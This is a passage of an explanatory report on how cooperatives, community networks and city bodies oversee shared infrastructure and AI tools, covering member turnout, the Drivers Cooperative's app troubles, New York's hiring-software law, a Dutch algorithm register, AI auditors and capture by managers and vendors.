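Community networks usually publish how many nodes they have. *Community Networks and Sustainability* sorts its fifteen networks into size bands by node count, from fewer than 100 to more than 10,000. Node counts measure joining and using a network, but a household can put up an antenna and never go to a meeting or help repair a neighbor's link.

Figures for the people who maintain the networks and make decisions are much harder to find, but the survey's short descriptions suggest that there are few. A group of computer enthusiasts built and maintains Funkfeuer in Austria, a small number of artists and other individuals ran Free2Air in Britain until 2015, and i4Free, on a Greek island, began as the initiative of a single professor. If ten people ran a network with 1,000 nodes, that would be one person per hundred nodes. This is lower than the turnout in most electric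 cooperatives, though the ten would be doing far more than voting.

Guifi.net's 2016 figures work out at about one internet provider for every 3,000 people served, and mostly providers take part in its compensation tables. The network has lasted with only a tiny share of its users attending, which counts against the idea that shared infrastructure needs mass participation. Shared infrastructure probably does need people who can tell when others are cheating, and guifi.net's providers have a financial reason to check.

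### Why platform workers take part or don't

People who find work through an app share much less than members of an electric cooperative, who at least have a grid and a bill in common. For *Platform cooperatives and the dilemmas of platform worker-member participation*, Mannan and Pek (2023) interviewed 21 founders and senior leaders, each from a different cooperative, and spoke to five of them twice. The cooperatives ranged from a bicycle delivery business with three members to a ride-hailing one with 34,500, and eight had twenty members or fewer.

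The leaders described more problems than successes. Many members ignored the formal meetings, some did far more than others, and on certain issues members had no say. Mannan and Pek explain this by four features that set platform cooperatives apart from ordinary worker cooperatives.

Some members work for several platforms at once, which researchers call multihoming. A driver may have the cooperative's app and a commercial rival's app open at the same time. The cooperatives mostly accept this because they can't guarantee anyone a full income. It can also save them money, since a driver already on the road for another company costs little to recruit. But a member who earns most of her living elsewhere has less time for the cooperative's meetings and less reason to go.

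Multihoming also leads cooperatives to offer members fewer chances to take part. One music cooperative cut back its meetings because most people involved had full-time jobs. A media cooperative closed some of its Slack channels to members because journalists in those channels also worked for other media groups. This could be a serious problem for the oversight of AI, because a ride-hailing cooperative whose drivers also work for rivals has a commercial reason to keep the details of its dispatch software from its own members.

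Physical distance also affects participation. Worker-members of a shop or factory meet every day, while drivers and cleaners mostly work alone. The founder of a delivery cooperative described riders sitting on the office couch and talking to the dispatcher before a shift, but a cooperative with members in several countries has no such office. A ride-hailing founder said drivers had no place to discover that they were all angry about the same thing.

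Online tools make up for some of this. Cleaners in one cooperative listened to meetings through earphones while working and stopped to comment. An artists' cooperative lets members propose and vote on resolutions through its website. In a waste collection cooperative, though, many members' phones lacked the memory to store the app, and the members who answered questions were mostly those who already used it well. Some cooperatives had adopted blockchain voting tools, which some members found too advanced.

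Platform cooperatives also need to be large. A ride-hailing app with few drivers has long waits, so passengers leave, and then the drivers leave too. The cooperatives therefore want to grow quickly, whereas traditional worker cooperatives often worry that growth will weaken participation. Mannan and Pek cite earlier research on Fairbnb, a cooperative alternative to Airbnb, where the core founders' need to decide quickly during expansion conflicted with democratic practice. A founder of a healthcare cooperative told them that some decisions went to the members and the board made others itself.

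Finally, members put in little or no money when they join. The founder of a news cooperative said it was easy to join and leave because members did not commit to a workplace, full-time work or any financial contribution. Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who can leave an organization easily have less reason to stay and complain. A member who paid €250 for a share in READ-COOP has a bit more reason to read the accounts. Raising the price of membership would probably improve turnout, but partly by keeping out the low-paid workers for whom many of these cooperatives exist.

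All of this comes from leaders, and ordinary members might explain their absence differently. A leader who gets no reply to an invitation may see apathy, while the member may have found the last meeting pointless. The interviews are good evidence of how participation fails, but not of how often it does. One leader reported that just under 20 percent of the artists' cooperative's members took part in its latest vote. The quorum (the minimum turnout for a valid vote) was apparently 10 percent. The cooperative had about 1,900 members, so roughly 190 could hold a valid vote and fewer than 100 could carry a resolution.

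### Consent or a dormant power

Some managers take low attendance at meetings as approval. When critics accused Delta EPA, an electric cooperative in the South, of excluding poor Black members, its general manager called members' absence "a vote of confidence in the board," according to Southern Changes' *A Question of Power*.

A stronger version of this argument treats the vote as a power that members hold in reserve. A member who gets reliable electricity at a fair price gains almost nothing by studying the candidates, because a single vote rarely decides anything. She can reasonably ignore the board until it does something bad. According to this argument, the directors know that members could then vote them out, so they avoid giving them a reason to.

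Jan TenBruggencate, who chaired Kauai's board, told ILSR that it would be convenient to believe members don't vote because the board is doing a good job. He said they might instead be frustrated, not understand the utility business well enough to choose, or see no difference between the candidates. Smith rejects outright the idea that low turnout means consent, arguing that many boards have arranged their elections to keep turnout low. Turnout would be low under any of these explanations, so how members act when they have a real choice is better evidence.

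At the Pedernales cooperative, the board used to appoint a committee that picked one candidate for each seat, almost always the incumbent, and challengers could run only as write-ins, the Hays Free Press reported. After the first open election in 2008, members voted by large margins to replace former leaders. Most members could not have known how the cooperative was run, so their earlier silence did not mean they approved. ILSR recounts that one member who asked about rooftop solar could not even get the names of the directors, while the manager was stealing hundreds of thousands of dollars.

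Local newspapers and a group of members uncovered the theft through investigation rather than a member vote. Lawsuits and pressure from legislators forced out the old board and management, and members voted on who replaced them. Members' voting power was real, but it took a scandal, newspaper reporting and a change in the rules before they used it.

La Plata is a better example of members using their votes in an ordinary year. Turnout was below 23 percent in 2016. It rose to about 28 percent in a later election after several community groups organized behind candidates who favored renewable energy, as Durango Herald's *Montoya, Landis, Unger win LPEA board seats* reports. In 2025 a challenger beat a two-term incumbent in one district, while two other incumbents won third terms, according to Durango Herald's *LPEA election results announced at co-op’s annual meeting*. It looks as though the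 members who vote judge directors individually, and about three quarters of members don't vote.

Wilson lost badly at Jackson Energy, but the cooperative banned proxy votes soon afterward. In 2010 it began a trial of the policy he had campaigned for, which lets members pay for energy-saving improvements through their electricity bills. In 2013 a newcomer defeated an incumbent. It is hard to know how much of this Wilson caused, but a contested election seems to have influenced the board even though fewer than 2 percent of members turned out.

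Flathead Electric in Montana received 4,817 ballots in 2026, but all three incumbents ran unopposed for the board, according to Daily Inter Lake's *Incumbent trustees reelected to Flathead Electric Cooperative board* (2026). The ballots decided two bylaw changes. A contested election with 7 percent turnout is probably a better check on directors than an uncontested one with 30 percent.

Members' power to turn out and vote when something goes wrong is likely to be weaker over AI than over electricity. TenBruggencate said that turnout rises when prices are too high or an issue is contentious, and Wilson found that voters cared about "that damned electric bill," not coal miners or the environment. Members see that bill every month, but if a dispatch algorithm gives a driver slightly fewer trips than her colleagues, she may never find out and so have no reason to vote in response.

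### Easier voting, paid time, delegates and lots

Making it easier to vote is the cheapest way to raise turnout, but it seems to help less than a competitive election does. La Plata introduced online voting in 2025, and 47 percent of voters used it. The announcement of the results credited online voting with a key role in raising turnout. A year later members could still vote online, but turnout fell four percentage points. The earlier election with about 28 percent turnout had no online voting.

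Cooperatives can reach their members when they want to. Farrell, Grimley and Stumo-Langer (2016) point out in *Re-Member-ing the Electric Cooperative* that one in Ohio collected 2,246 comments from members against a proposed federal rule on carbon emissions, more than twice the number who usually vote for its board. Entertainment attracts fewer members. The Jackson Energy meeting at which Wilson lost had food, a gospel band, an antique car show and a skydiver trailing an enormous American flag.

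Paying people for their time makes sense for small groups. Directors already receive from a few thousand dollars to more than $50,000 a year for what is usually less than a half-time job, according to ILSR. Ordinary members generally have to give up an evening or lose wages to take part. Paying all 10,000 members of the imaginary cooperative $25 an hour to attend a two-hour meeting would cost $500,000. Paying 51 of them the same rate for six eight-hour days would cost $61,200, or about $6 per member. There is little evidence on how much payment increases participation in cooperatives, but the smaller group would at least have enough time to study a contract.

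Delegates also save other members' time, but they leave members further removed from decisions. Many local electric cooperatives jointly own a larger one that generates their power, and the local boards choose its directors. Kit Carson Electric Cooperative in New Mexico signed a long contract with one of these larger cooperatives, Tri-State, in 2000. Farrell and colleagues report that Kit Carson was later paying 8 cents per kilowatt-hour when the wholesale price was about 4 cents. Tri-State first asked for $132 million to let Kit Carson leave, then $37 million. A Kit Carson member who wanted cheaper power had to persuade her own board, which then had to bargain with a cooperative that Kit Carson partly owned. Delegates would probably work better for AI if members could see how each one voted and replace them between elections.

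Choosing a panel by lot deals with the problem that voters differ from non-voters, which higher turnout may not fix. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 members oppose a new AI tool and 4,000 support it, but supporters are twice as likely to vote. At 8 percent turnout, members would approve the tool by about 457 votes to 343. A random panel of 51 members, about a sixteenth of the number who voted, would have a majority against the tool about 93 percent of the time before any discussion. Pek has argued elsewhere for filling some positions in worker-owned firms by lot, to keep a small group from holding on to them.

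Governments have used representative panels more than cooperatives have. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which met from 2016 to 2018, had 99 members, recruited by a polling company to match the population by age, sex, region and social class. They spent several weekends studying abortion law and recommended a change. Voters made the final decision in May 2018, when about two thirds backed repeal of the constitutional ban.

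People can refuse to serve. If one in ten accepts, a cooperative has to invite 510 members to fill 51 places, and those who accept may be the same people who vote. Paying members who serve should help. A small panel can also miss a minority by chance. A group that makes up 5 percent of members would have no one on about 7 in 100 panels of that size, so it makes sense to reserve places for the people a tool affects most.

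A panel that only advises would be as easy to overrule as Oakland's commission. A cooperative could instead put a rule in its bylaws that a panel's refusal of a tool stands unless the members vote to reverse it. Members at La Plata and Flathead changed their bylaws by ballot in 2026, so they could add such a rule without a change in the law.

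## Whether local bodies have the technical skill

A 51-member panel serving for six days would have time to study an AI tool, but its members might still be unable to tell whether the tool works. When a link in a community network fails, the affected household loses its connection and reports it. Members of an electric cooperative can notice a power cut without training. But an AI tool can fail in ways that the people it affects can't see, because each result looks plausible and the fault appears only when somebody compares thousands of results.

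If police stop a driver because a camera misread her plate, she knows the system made one mistake, but she can't know whether it makes more mistakes about people from her neighborhood. A job applicant rejected by a screening program knows even less, since employers reject plenty of good applicants anyway.

### How many cases it takes to find a biased tool

Suppose 3 percent of a license plate reader's alerts about drivers from the east side of a town are false, compared with 2 percent for the west side. To confirm a suspected difference, a review body takes a random sample of alerts from each side and compares each photograph with the plate number the system reported.

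A small sample won't settle the matter. Among 100 alerts from each side they should expect three false ones and two, and by chance they could easily find two and three. Statisticians usually decide in advance how much risk of error to accept. A significance level of 5 percent means that if the two rates are really the same, the review has a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference anyway. Power of 80 percent means that if the rates really are 2 and 3 percent, the review has an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. The number of alerts to check on each side is then about

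(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. The second bracket measures how much the counts vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample size.

The two sides together produce about 7,600 alerts, which take about 640 hours at five minutes each. Oakland's commission has nine volunteers and no staff. Its members would need about seven months to get through the alerts if each gave ten hours a month and did no other commission work. The table shows how the work changes with the east side's rate while the west side's stays at 2 percent.

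| East side's false alerts | Alerts to check on each side | Total hours | Months for nine volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 13,800 | 2,300 | 26 |
| 3% | 3,800 | 640 | 7 |
| 4% | 1,140 | 190 | 2 |
| 6% | 370 | 62 | less than 1 |

Volunteers could therefore catch a badly biased tool but would probably miss a slightly biased one. A small town might not produce 7,600 alerts even in several years. If the vendor changed its software in the fourth month, the reviewers would be averaging two different products. Once they had confirmed a gap, they would probably need an engineer and the vendor's help to find the cause, which might be poor street lighting or one badly aimed camera.

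Oversight takes less work if the department records results as it goes. Los Angeles officers already have to verify each alert before acting on it. If they also recorded what they found in a form outsiders could read, a commission could compare neighborhoods in an afternoon and then spot-check the entries. A body without technical staff would do well to require such a record before it approves a tool, because it is hard to reconstruct later.

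### The Drivers Cooperative

Running a tool takes more skill than checking one. The Drivers Cooperative, a driver-owned ride-hailing company in New York City, tried to build its own app, and the attempt nearly put it out of business. The most detailed account is Tortorici's *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (2026). He spent three months in New York from April 2024, observed the cooperative for more than six months and read its financial statements and internal messages. He also held sixteen interviews with co-founders, drivers and staff, including a group interview with five board members. He found interviewees through other interviewees, and people hesitated to talk because the cooperative was in such trouble at the time.

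The cooperative grew out of classes for drivers. In 2019 Erik Forman, a labor organizer with a taxi license, won a grant to study worker ownership with Uber drivers. Forman recalls in *Materialization* that more than 300 drivers were interested and elected about two dozen to take part. The cooperative launched publicly in May 2021. Forman became president, and the other leaders were Ken Lewis, an experienced driver, and Alissa Orlando, a former Uber manager. It was a multistakeholder cooperative, in which staff had two board seats and riders had a consultative role.

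At first the cooperative grew quickly. In 2022 its drivers completed 165,000 trips and it took in $6.1 million. It had raised $300,000 from foundations that support cooperatives and another $1.6 million through crowdfunding.

The software problems had already started by then. *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share* (Khafagy, 2024) reports that the cooperative had promised drivers $30 an hour when Uber drivers averaged $19. But it dispatched rides with Limosys, limousine software that recorded trips but could not track how long a driver had been on the road. Staff used spreadsheets instead, and later drivers had to phone in their hours. Steven Suway, then the cooperative's data engineer, says he warned Forman several times in 2021 that the data to support the guarantee did not exist. The cooperative replied that the guarantee was "very real" and that it had paid out $225,116 in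 top-ups by November 2023, on about $9 million of trips. It eventually automated the calculation, but until then drivers had no reliable record to check their top-ups against.

The new app was supposed to solve this problem, but it was much harder to build than the founders expected, because a ride-hailing app has to match drivers with passengers continuously, follow both on a map and plan routes, all within seconds. The cooperative spent $600,000 on the app in 2022, mostly from grants. Tortorici says a reasonably cheap engineer in New York costs $150 to $200 an hour, so the money would have paid for 3,000 to 4,000 hours, or about two engineers for a year. Drivers earned $20 to $40 an hour, and many resented the expense.

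Jason Prado, a former Facebook engineer who led the engineering team, told Khafagy that they routinely worked 16-hour days while Forman kept changing what he wanted. All 11 members of the team resigned in July 2022. (Tortorici and Forman both count nine resignations, and Tortorici dates the resignation letter to June.) Forman and the other leaders said that the people who left had underperformed. Forman also told Khafagy that professional staff had refused to answer to working-class, mostly immigrant drivers.

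In December 2023, a driver described the app's problems in an internal chat. Bugs disrupted trips, and the app could not handle shared rides. It also had no way to prove that a driver had finished a job, so the brokers who subcontracted some of the rides could withhold payment. Engineering and maintenance cost almost $50,000 a month, about all the cooperative had left after paying drivers.

When Tortorici landed in New York on April 26, 2024, he tried to book a ride from the airport, but the app did not work because the cooperative had stopped paying for the Google services it ran on. That summer three full-time staff and a few volunteers kept the business going. The cooperative had recruited about 12,000 drivers, but fewer than 50 drove full-time and about 50 more drove part-time or occasionally. They had gone back to the limousine software and made their living from subcontracted rides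 for disabled passengers.

A small organization struggles to pay for software because it has few members to share the bill. If engineering had cost $50,000 a month, the 100 or so remaining drivers would each have owed about $500, compared with about $4 if 12,000 working drivers had shared the cost.

The app survived. Forman left the board in October 2023 and kept working on it with engineers through a new company, fixing bugs and offering it to cooperatives elsewhere. Drivers in Minneapolis began recruiting with it in June 2024, and a sister cooperative in Colorado adopted it a few months later. By Tortorici's account, between October 2023 and June 2024 the New York cooperative had no app and the engineers had no cooperative using theirs. His title compares the split between the two groups to the failure of a seal between engine parts under pressure.

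He does not claim that the app alone caused the collapse. The people he interviewed also blamed thin margins, lack of money, poor bylaws and power struggles, and some of them had reasons to blame one another. But when he asked what the biggest challenge was, most members named the app. One driver suspected that the developers charged more than the market rate. The members could vote on the board, but apparently had nobody on their side who could tell them whether the driver was right.

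Their ownership did not give them control of the software either, because the engineers held the code. READ-COOP, which employs its own developers, has avoided this problem so far. A cooperative that hires outside developers could require in the contract that it keep a working copy of the code, though it would still need someone who knew how to run it.

Tortorici reports that the New York cooperative had reconnected with its app by September 2025. Writing five years after the launch, Forman says the cooperative still operates, makes a narrow profit and is on the third version of its app. He counts more than 300,000 trips and $12 million in revenue in total. Roughly half of each came in 2022, so business has been much slower since then. Forman thinks the greatest barrier was internal, writing that "we are in fact our own worst enemies."

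### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's government has far more money than a drivers' cooperative, and it has tried to regulate AI that private companies use. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers programs that private employers and city agencies use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. When it took effect in July 2023, it was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024).

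An employer that uses such a tool has to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates, who can ask for another kind of assessment. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by sex, race and ethnicity, dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool recommends 20 percent of the men who apply and 15 percent of the women, the women's ratio is 0.75. None of these duties requires an employer to stop using a tool that scores badly.

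The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective." DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

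Even if some of the 17 were minor or mistaken, the difference is very large. It can't be due to secret data or advanced mathematics, since both groups read the same published documents. The department did not use its own workbook for such reviews or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, whose staff could have helped. So New York had some of the skill it needed, but the people making the decisions did not use it. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

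The department also relied on complaints to decide what to investigate. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75 percent never reached the department. Better call handling would fix that, but it would not bring in many complaints, because a rejected applicant cannot see how selection rates differ between groups. Complaints work well for a broken elevator or an unpaid wage, but someone has to look for biased scores without waiting for a complaint.

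Two other gaps in the law make this harder. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers them, because the final version applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Some say their tools do neither. Many employers also don't record applicants' race and gender. An employer that knows the race of only one applicant in five needs five times as many applicants as one that knows everyone's race to get a sample of the same size. The applicants who answer the question may also differ from those who don't.

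New York has similar trouble with its own software. In 2023 State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli criticized the city's "ad hoc" control of AI in its agencies. A follow-up in August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out his recommendations (City & State, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). The city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for hearing the public's concerns about them. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. A spokesperson pointed out that the city's annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithms.

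### What outsiders could learn from a Dutch algorithm register

A complete list would be a start, but its value depends on what each entry contains. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the algorithm register of an unnamed Dutch city, which describes 18 systems in use and two retired ones. They picked Avola, a program the city labels high-risk, which helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola's makers wrote its rules to match the law, and legal experts check them. The program does not learn from data.

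Of the eight participants, four worked for the city, two for the municipal ombudsman, who handles residents' complaints about the city, and two for organizations that campaign on digital rights and open government. The researchers interviewed the officials and held workshops in which six participants marked up a large printed map of Avola and the bodies that oversee it, adding whatever they thought was missing.

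The outsiders could learn from the register which data Avola uses, which laws it applies and how to complain. They could also see that a caseworker makes the final decision and that the city had carried out two risk assessments, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights. The register listed each assessment only as "Yes". It did not show who took part, what they found or whether the assessments covered the current version of the software.

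The campaigners wanted to know how the program worked in detail and what happened to complaints. They noted that a caseworker's final say might not mean much if she was short of time. The ombudsman's staff were less interested in the software than in what the process was like for a claimant, and one of them said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power." The officials explained that the aldermen, who run the city's administration, had commissioned Avola and rely on the risk assessments when they decide whether to approve a system.

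The city then let the researchers read the fundamental-rights assessment. It contained no error rate, and its answer to a question about errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it." It mentioned legal tests before launch but did not describe them. One official suggested that the city lacked the expertise or resources to do the assessment properly. The aldermen who rely on such documents therefore had little more information than the public.

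De Troya and colleagues also think the city may handle complaints one at a time and never pool them. If Avola mishandled people with outdated records, for example, each might get a correction while the program kept making the same mistake. The researchers' scenario is hypothetical, and they found no evidence that it had happened or that Avola had violated anyone's rights.

The study is small, and no benefit claimants or developers took part. It covers a single program in a city that was willing to let researchers study it, so a typical city's register is unlikely to be better. Avola should also be one of the easier tools to explain. If one of its rules is wrong, the mistake affects everyone in the same situation, and a welfare lawyer might find it by reading the rules, without needing 3,800 cases. The outsiders had the legal knowledge to try this, or knew people who did, but the register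 did not include the rules.

The register may still have done some good inside the city. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research showing that keeping a register makes officials take stock of their systems and think about the risks.

### Hiring specialists

Paying experts is the most straightforward remedy, and New York has begun to try it. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which warns companies to expect tougher enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions. The division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, as Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports. That case was about pay, and it is hard to tell how much the analysts contributed to the settlement. But finding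 underpayment across thousands of workers requires comparing records, so the same skills should carry over to examining hiring software.

The city council also passed laws in 2025 requiring the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the tools that city agencies use and handle complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. In July City Hall said the budget included six positions and work was moving ahead, but by August it had announced nothing more.

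Six people is not many for a city of New York's size. A full-time employee works roughly 1,900 hours a year, so six could complete about eighteen checks as big as the plate-reader example if they did nothing else. They would have to limit full checks to the tools that could do the most harm and use smaller samples for the rest. Most towns could not justify hiring even one such specialist, and one person might not know enough about both welfare law and image recognition to check both kinds of tool.

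### Sharing the work between cities

The GovAI Coalition tries to address the lack of technical skill by having governments share what they know. The city of San José started it in 2023, and hundreds of public agencies have since joined, most of them American local governments. Members have written documents that any agency can copy, including a template AI policy, a standard vendor agreement and a fact sheet on which vendors describe how they trained and tested their products.

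For a town clerk who has never bought an AI tool, this is much better than starting from nothing. The fact sheet contains the right questions, and a vendor may take them more seriously when many customers ask for the same form. But the vendor fills in the form, so somebody in the town still has to recognize a poor answer, such as a laboratory accuracy figure that doesn't show how the tool performs on wet roads at night. There is little public evidence on whether members have rejected or fixed more tools because of the coalition's documents.

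Cities would gain more from sharing tests. Ten towns with the same cameras could each check 760 alerts, spending 64 hours each, and together reach the 7,600 needed in the example. They would need to use the same version of the software and record results in the same way, and the pooled result would not reveal a problem peculiar to one town's streets. Small organizations can share software too. Drivers in Colorado and Minneapolis started with the app that the Drivers Cooperative in New York had developed.

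### University partners

Universities have the expertise and often work without charge. The Dutch study gave the city a free safety analysis that went further than the ombudsman's staff could have gone with the register alone. In New York, Cornell University researchers reported low compliance with the hiring law well before the Comptroller did.

Academic work has drawbacks as oversight, though. Researchers study what interests them and what journals will publish, and they move on when the grant ends. De Troya and colleagues could read the internal assessment only because the city agreed, and they do not name the city, so a welfare claimant there who read the paper would not know it was about her own benefits office. Agencies also do not have to act on what researchers find. The Comptroller's audit covered enforcement up to June 2025, and by then specialists already knew about the problems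 with the hiring law.

A city can fix some of this with a written agreement. It could give a university regular access to records, pay for a yearly check and require the results to go to the council and the public under the city's name.

### AI systems as auditors

AI could do much of the checking, and the easiest use is reading documents. A language model can compare 32 published audits with a list of legal requirements in minutes, and a clerk can then verify each problem it reports.

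Checking individual cases is harder because the auditor also makes mistakes. Suppose the town's reviewers have an AI system compare the photographs with the plates. It misses one false alert in ten and wrongly marks 2 percent of the correct alerts as false. If the reviewers accepted its counts, they would get false alert rates of about 3.8 percent for the west side and 4.6 percent for the east, when the true rates are 2 and 3 percent.

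They would do better to check only the alerts that the system marks as false and throw out any it marked wrongly. To make up for the false alerts it misses, they would need a slightly larger sample, about 4,300 alerts on each side. The system would mark about 360 of these in total. Checking them would take the volunteers about 30 hours, or one evening each, instead of 640 hours.

The auditor may have the same weakness as the tool. If poor street lighting makes plates on the east side hard for the tool to read, it probably makes them hard for the auditor too. Suppose the auditor misses 40 percent of the false alerts from the east side and 10 percent of those from the west. The reviewers would then count a false alert rate of 1.8 percent on both sides and conclude that the tool was fair. To rule this out, they would have to check roughly 1,000 alerts from each side that the auditor had passed,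 which would take about 175 hours. That still leaves them with a third of the original work.

These figures are invented, and cities have published little about using AI this way. The calculation suggests that AI could let a small commission carry out a serious check, as long as people verify a sample of its work and the AI auditor comes from a different vendor than the tool it checks.

An AI auditor would be even better suited to a rule-based program like Avola. A model could invent hundreds of claimants, including awkward cases such as a student who shares a flat with a working parent, and run them through the program. A welfare lawyer could then review the results that seemed to conflict with the law. The ombudsman's staff could commission such a test now if the city gave them a copy of Avola. An AI auditor with access only to the register would learn as little about Avola's errors as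 the staff did.

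## Capture by managers, vendors and agencies

People who understand an AI tool can still fail to oversee it if someone else decides what information they get and when they vote. Capture occurs when the people an oversight body is meant to oversee, or a narrow group with its own interests, control that body. It rarely involves bribery. A manager can keep a part-time board uninformed, a vendor can get its product into use before anyone reviews it, and an agency can help write the exceptions to the law that regulates it.

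### The manager of Pedernales

Directors of an electric cooperative typically meet about once a month. The general manager is there every day, drafts the agenda and deals with the lawyers and accountants. A director who suspects a problem usually has to ask the manager's staff for the evidence.

Bennie Fuelberg ran Pedernales, the central Texas cooperative, for three decades. Its 17 directors chose the board's members themselves, according to the Associated Press (2015), and an "emeritus" program gave retired directors pay and benefits for life. Directors therefore had little reason to quarrel with him. Executives and their spouses charged about $700,000 to the cooperative's credit cards between 2002 and 2006, including first-class flights and Celine Dion tickets.

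Fuelberg was much better at hiding the payments that led to his conviction. Prosecutors said that from 1996 to 2007 he sent the cooperative's money to his brother Curtis, a lobbyist, without telling the board. It went through the cooperative's outside law firm. According to KUT (2010), an Austin radio station, Fuelberg testified that he had suggested to Walter Demond, the firm's lead lawyer on the account, that the firm hire Curtis while the cooperative put up $5,000 a month. Prosecutors also traced payments to a director's son. They said Fuelberg had taken oversight of the legal bills away from other managers, according to Public Citizen Texas, a consumer advocacy group.

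Demond helped arrange $700,000 in payments, according to the Hays Free Press' *Former PEC lawyer found guilty of theft, money laundering*. At $5,000 a month, payments reach that total in just under twelve years. Pedernales had more than 200,000 members, so the scheme cost each about two and a half cents a month. Nobody would have noticed that on a bill, and a director who read the accounts would have seen a legal expense.

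In 2007 a small group of members sued over the directors' salaries, and the lawsuit opened the cooperative's affairs to scrutiny. In December 2010 a jury convicted Fuelberg of theft, money laundering and misapplying property he held in trust. Public Citizen Texas reported that the court sentenced him to five years' probation, 300 days in jail and 1,000 hours of community service, and ordered him to repay $126,000. A jury later convicted Demond of theft and money laundering. He got ten years' probation and 500 days in jail, to be served 100 days a year.

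A day after a grand jury indicted Demond, the law firm agreed to pay the cooperative $4.1 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Law Firm to Pay $4.1M to Settle Suit Over Ex-Partner's Alleged Activities*. After Fuelberg's conviction, the cooperative sought restitution for its total losses, which it put at $8.8 million. That figure included $716,000 in misapplied money and a larger sum, $961,875, for the forensic investigation, the Hays Free Press reported.

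Over three elections, members voted out the old directors, and an elected board of seven replaced the board of 17. State legislators proposed laws requiring open meetings, open records and smaller voting districts. At the time, a candidate had to campaign to the whole membership, which the Hays Free Press put at about twice as many people as a Texas state representative serves. The cooperative's new leaders told the Associated Press that it now fixes outages faster and has cut excess staff.

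These problems are not specific to electricity. A manager who wants a particular dispatch or billing system can choose which error figures the board sees, and directors find a software invoice as hard to question as a legal one. Drivers in the New York cooperative who suspected their engineers of overcharging had the same difficulty.

### Whether cooperatives turn into ordinary firms

Pedernales seems to fit an old prediction about cooperatives. More than a century ago, the British reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb argued that workers' cooperatives either fail as businesses or stop being democratic. Later writers called this the degeneration thesis, which covers two separate processes.

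Members of a workers' cooperative can earn more by hiring a new worker as an employee than by admitting her as a member. Suppose ten members share €500,000 a year equally, and an eleventh worker would bring in another €40,000. If she joins as a member, they split €540,000 eleven ways and each share falls from €50,000 to about €49,100. If they hire her for €35,000 instead, the ten of them split €505,000 and each gets €50,500. If they replace each retiring member with an employee, the cooperative ends up with a few owners and a large staff.

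The other process concerns power inside the organization and applies to any cooperative that grows. The sociologist Robert Michels, who studied socialist parties before the First World War, argued that large organizations need full-time officials, who gain knowledge that ordinary members lack and use it to stay in charge. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. The lifetime benefits at Pedernales closely fit this pattern.

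The evidence is mixed on whether cooperatives and community networks become more like ordinary firms over time. Mondragón, the Basque federation, expanded by buying and opening subsidiaries where most workers were not members. READ-COOP's attendance has fallen from 62 percent to 29 percent as it has grown, and most of the professional providers on guifi.net are now for-profit companies. But the economists Saul Estrin and Derek Jones (1992) studied French workers' cooperatives over the 1970s and found little sign that older ones were turning into ordinary firms. Pedernales also recovered. Its members voted out the directors once they had open elections, which an ordinary firm's customers could not have done.

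"Iron law" is probably too strong. Degeneration seems to be a tendency that members can reverse, but reversing it at Pedernales took a lawsuit, newspaper investigations and criminal prosecutions. An AI cooperative could degenerate for a long time before anyone had grounds for any of these.

### Getting a tool in before the review

Vendors have the most influence before a council is asked to decide, and the simplest way to use it is to offer a free trial. When the city council of Lakewood, California, reviewed a Flock pilot on March 24, 2026, 59 license plate readers and 10 video cameras were already in place at busy locations, according to the City of Lakewood's *Council Recap* (2026). More than 40 people spoke, and the council considered an agreement to keep parts of the system.

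By that stage the police can point to cases the cameras helped with. Opponents have no comparable evidence, because nobody can show which searches a resident would have objected to. The free Axon pilot in Los Angeles works the same way. In Flower Mound, Texas, by contrast, the police brought a 60-day, "no-obligation" trial at five locations to the town council before starting it. Community Impact (2023) reported that members worried about privacy and how long the system kept its images, and tabled the item. A trial is a good way to learn about a tool if the council votes on it first and sets the measures of success and a removal date.

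Donated technology is exempt from the review where the rules apply only to spending. Philadelphia's police started a drone program with nine drones donated by the Philadelphia Police Foundation, a non-profit. Councilmember Rue Landau, who chairs the council's technology committee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the gift let the department begin without independent oversight. The police then planned to expand the program citywide and to watch crowds at World Cup matches that summer. An ordinance can close this gap by covering use as well as purchase.

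Grants come with deadlines and require promises to an outside funder. In 2026 Detroit's council was about to vote on whether the police could apply for $2.2 million from the US Department of Justice for drones when members learned that the city had submitted the application weeks earlier. The early submission violated the city code, and the city considered withdrawing the application, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. If nobody had noticed, the council might have had to choose between accepting the drones and returning the $2.2 million.

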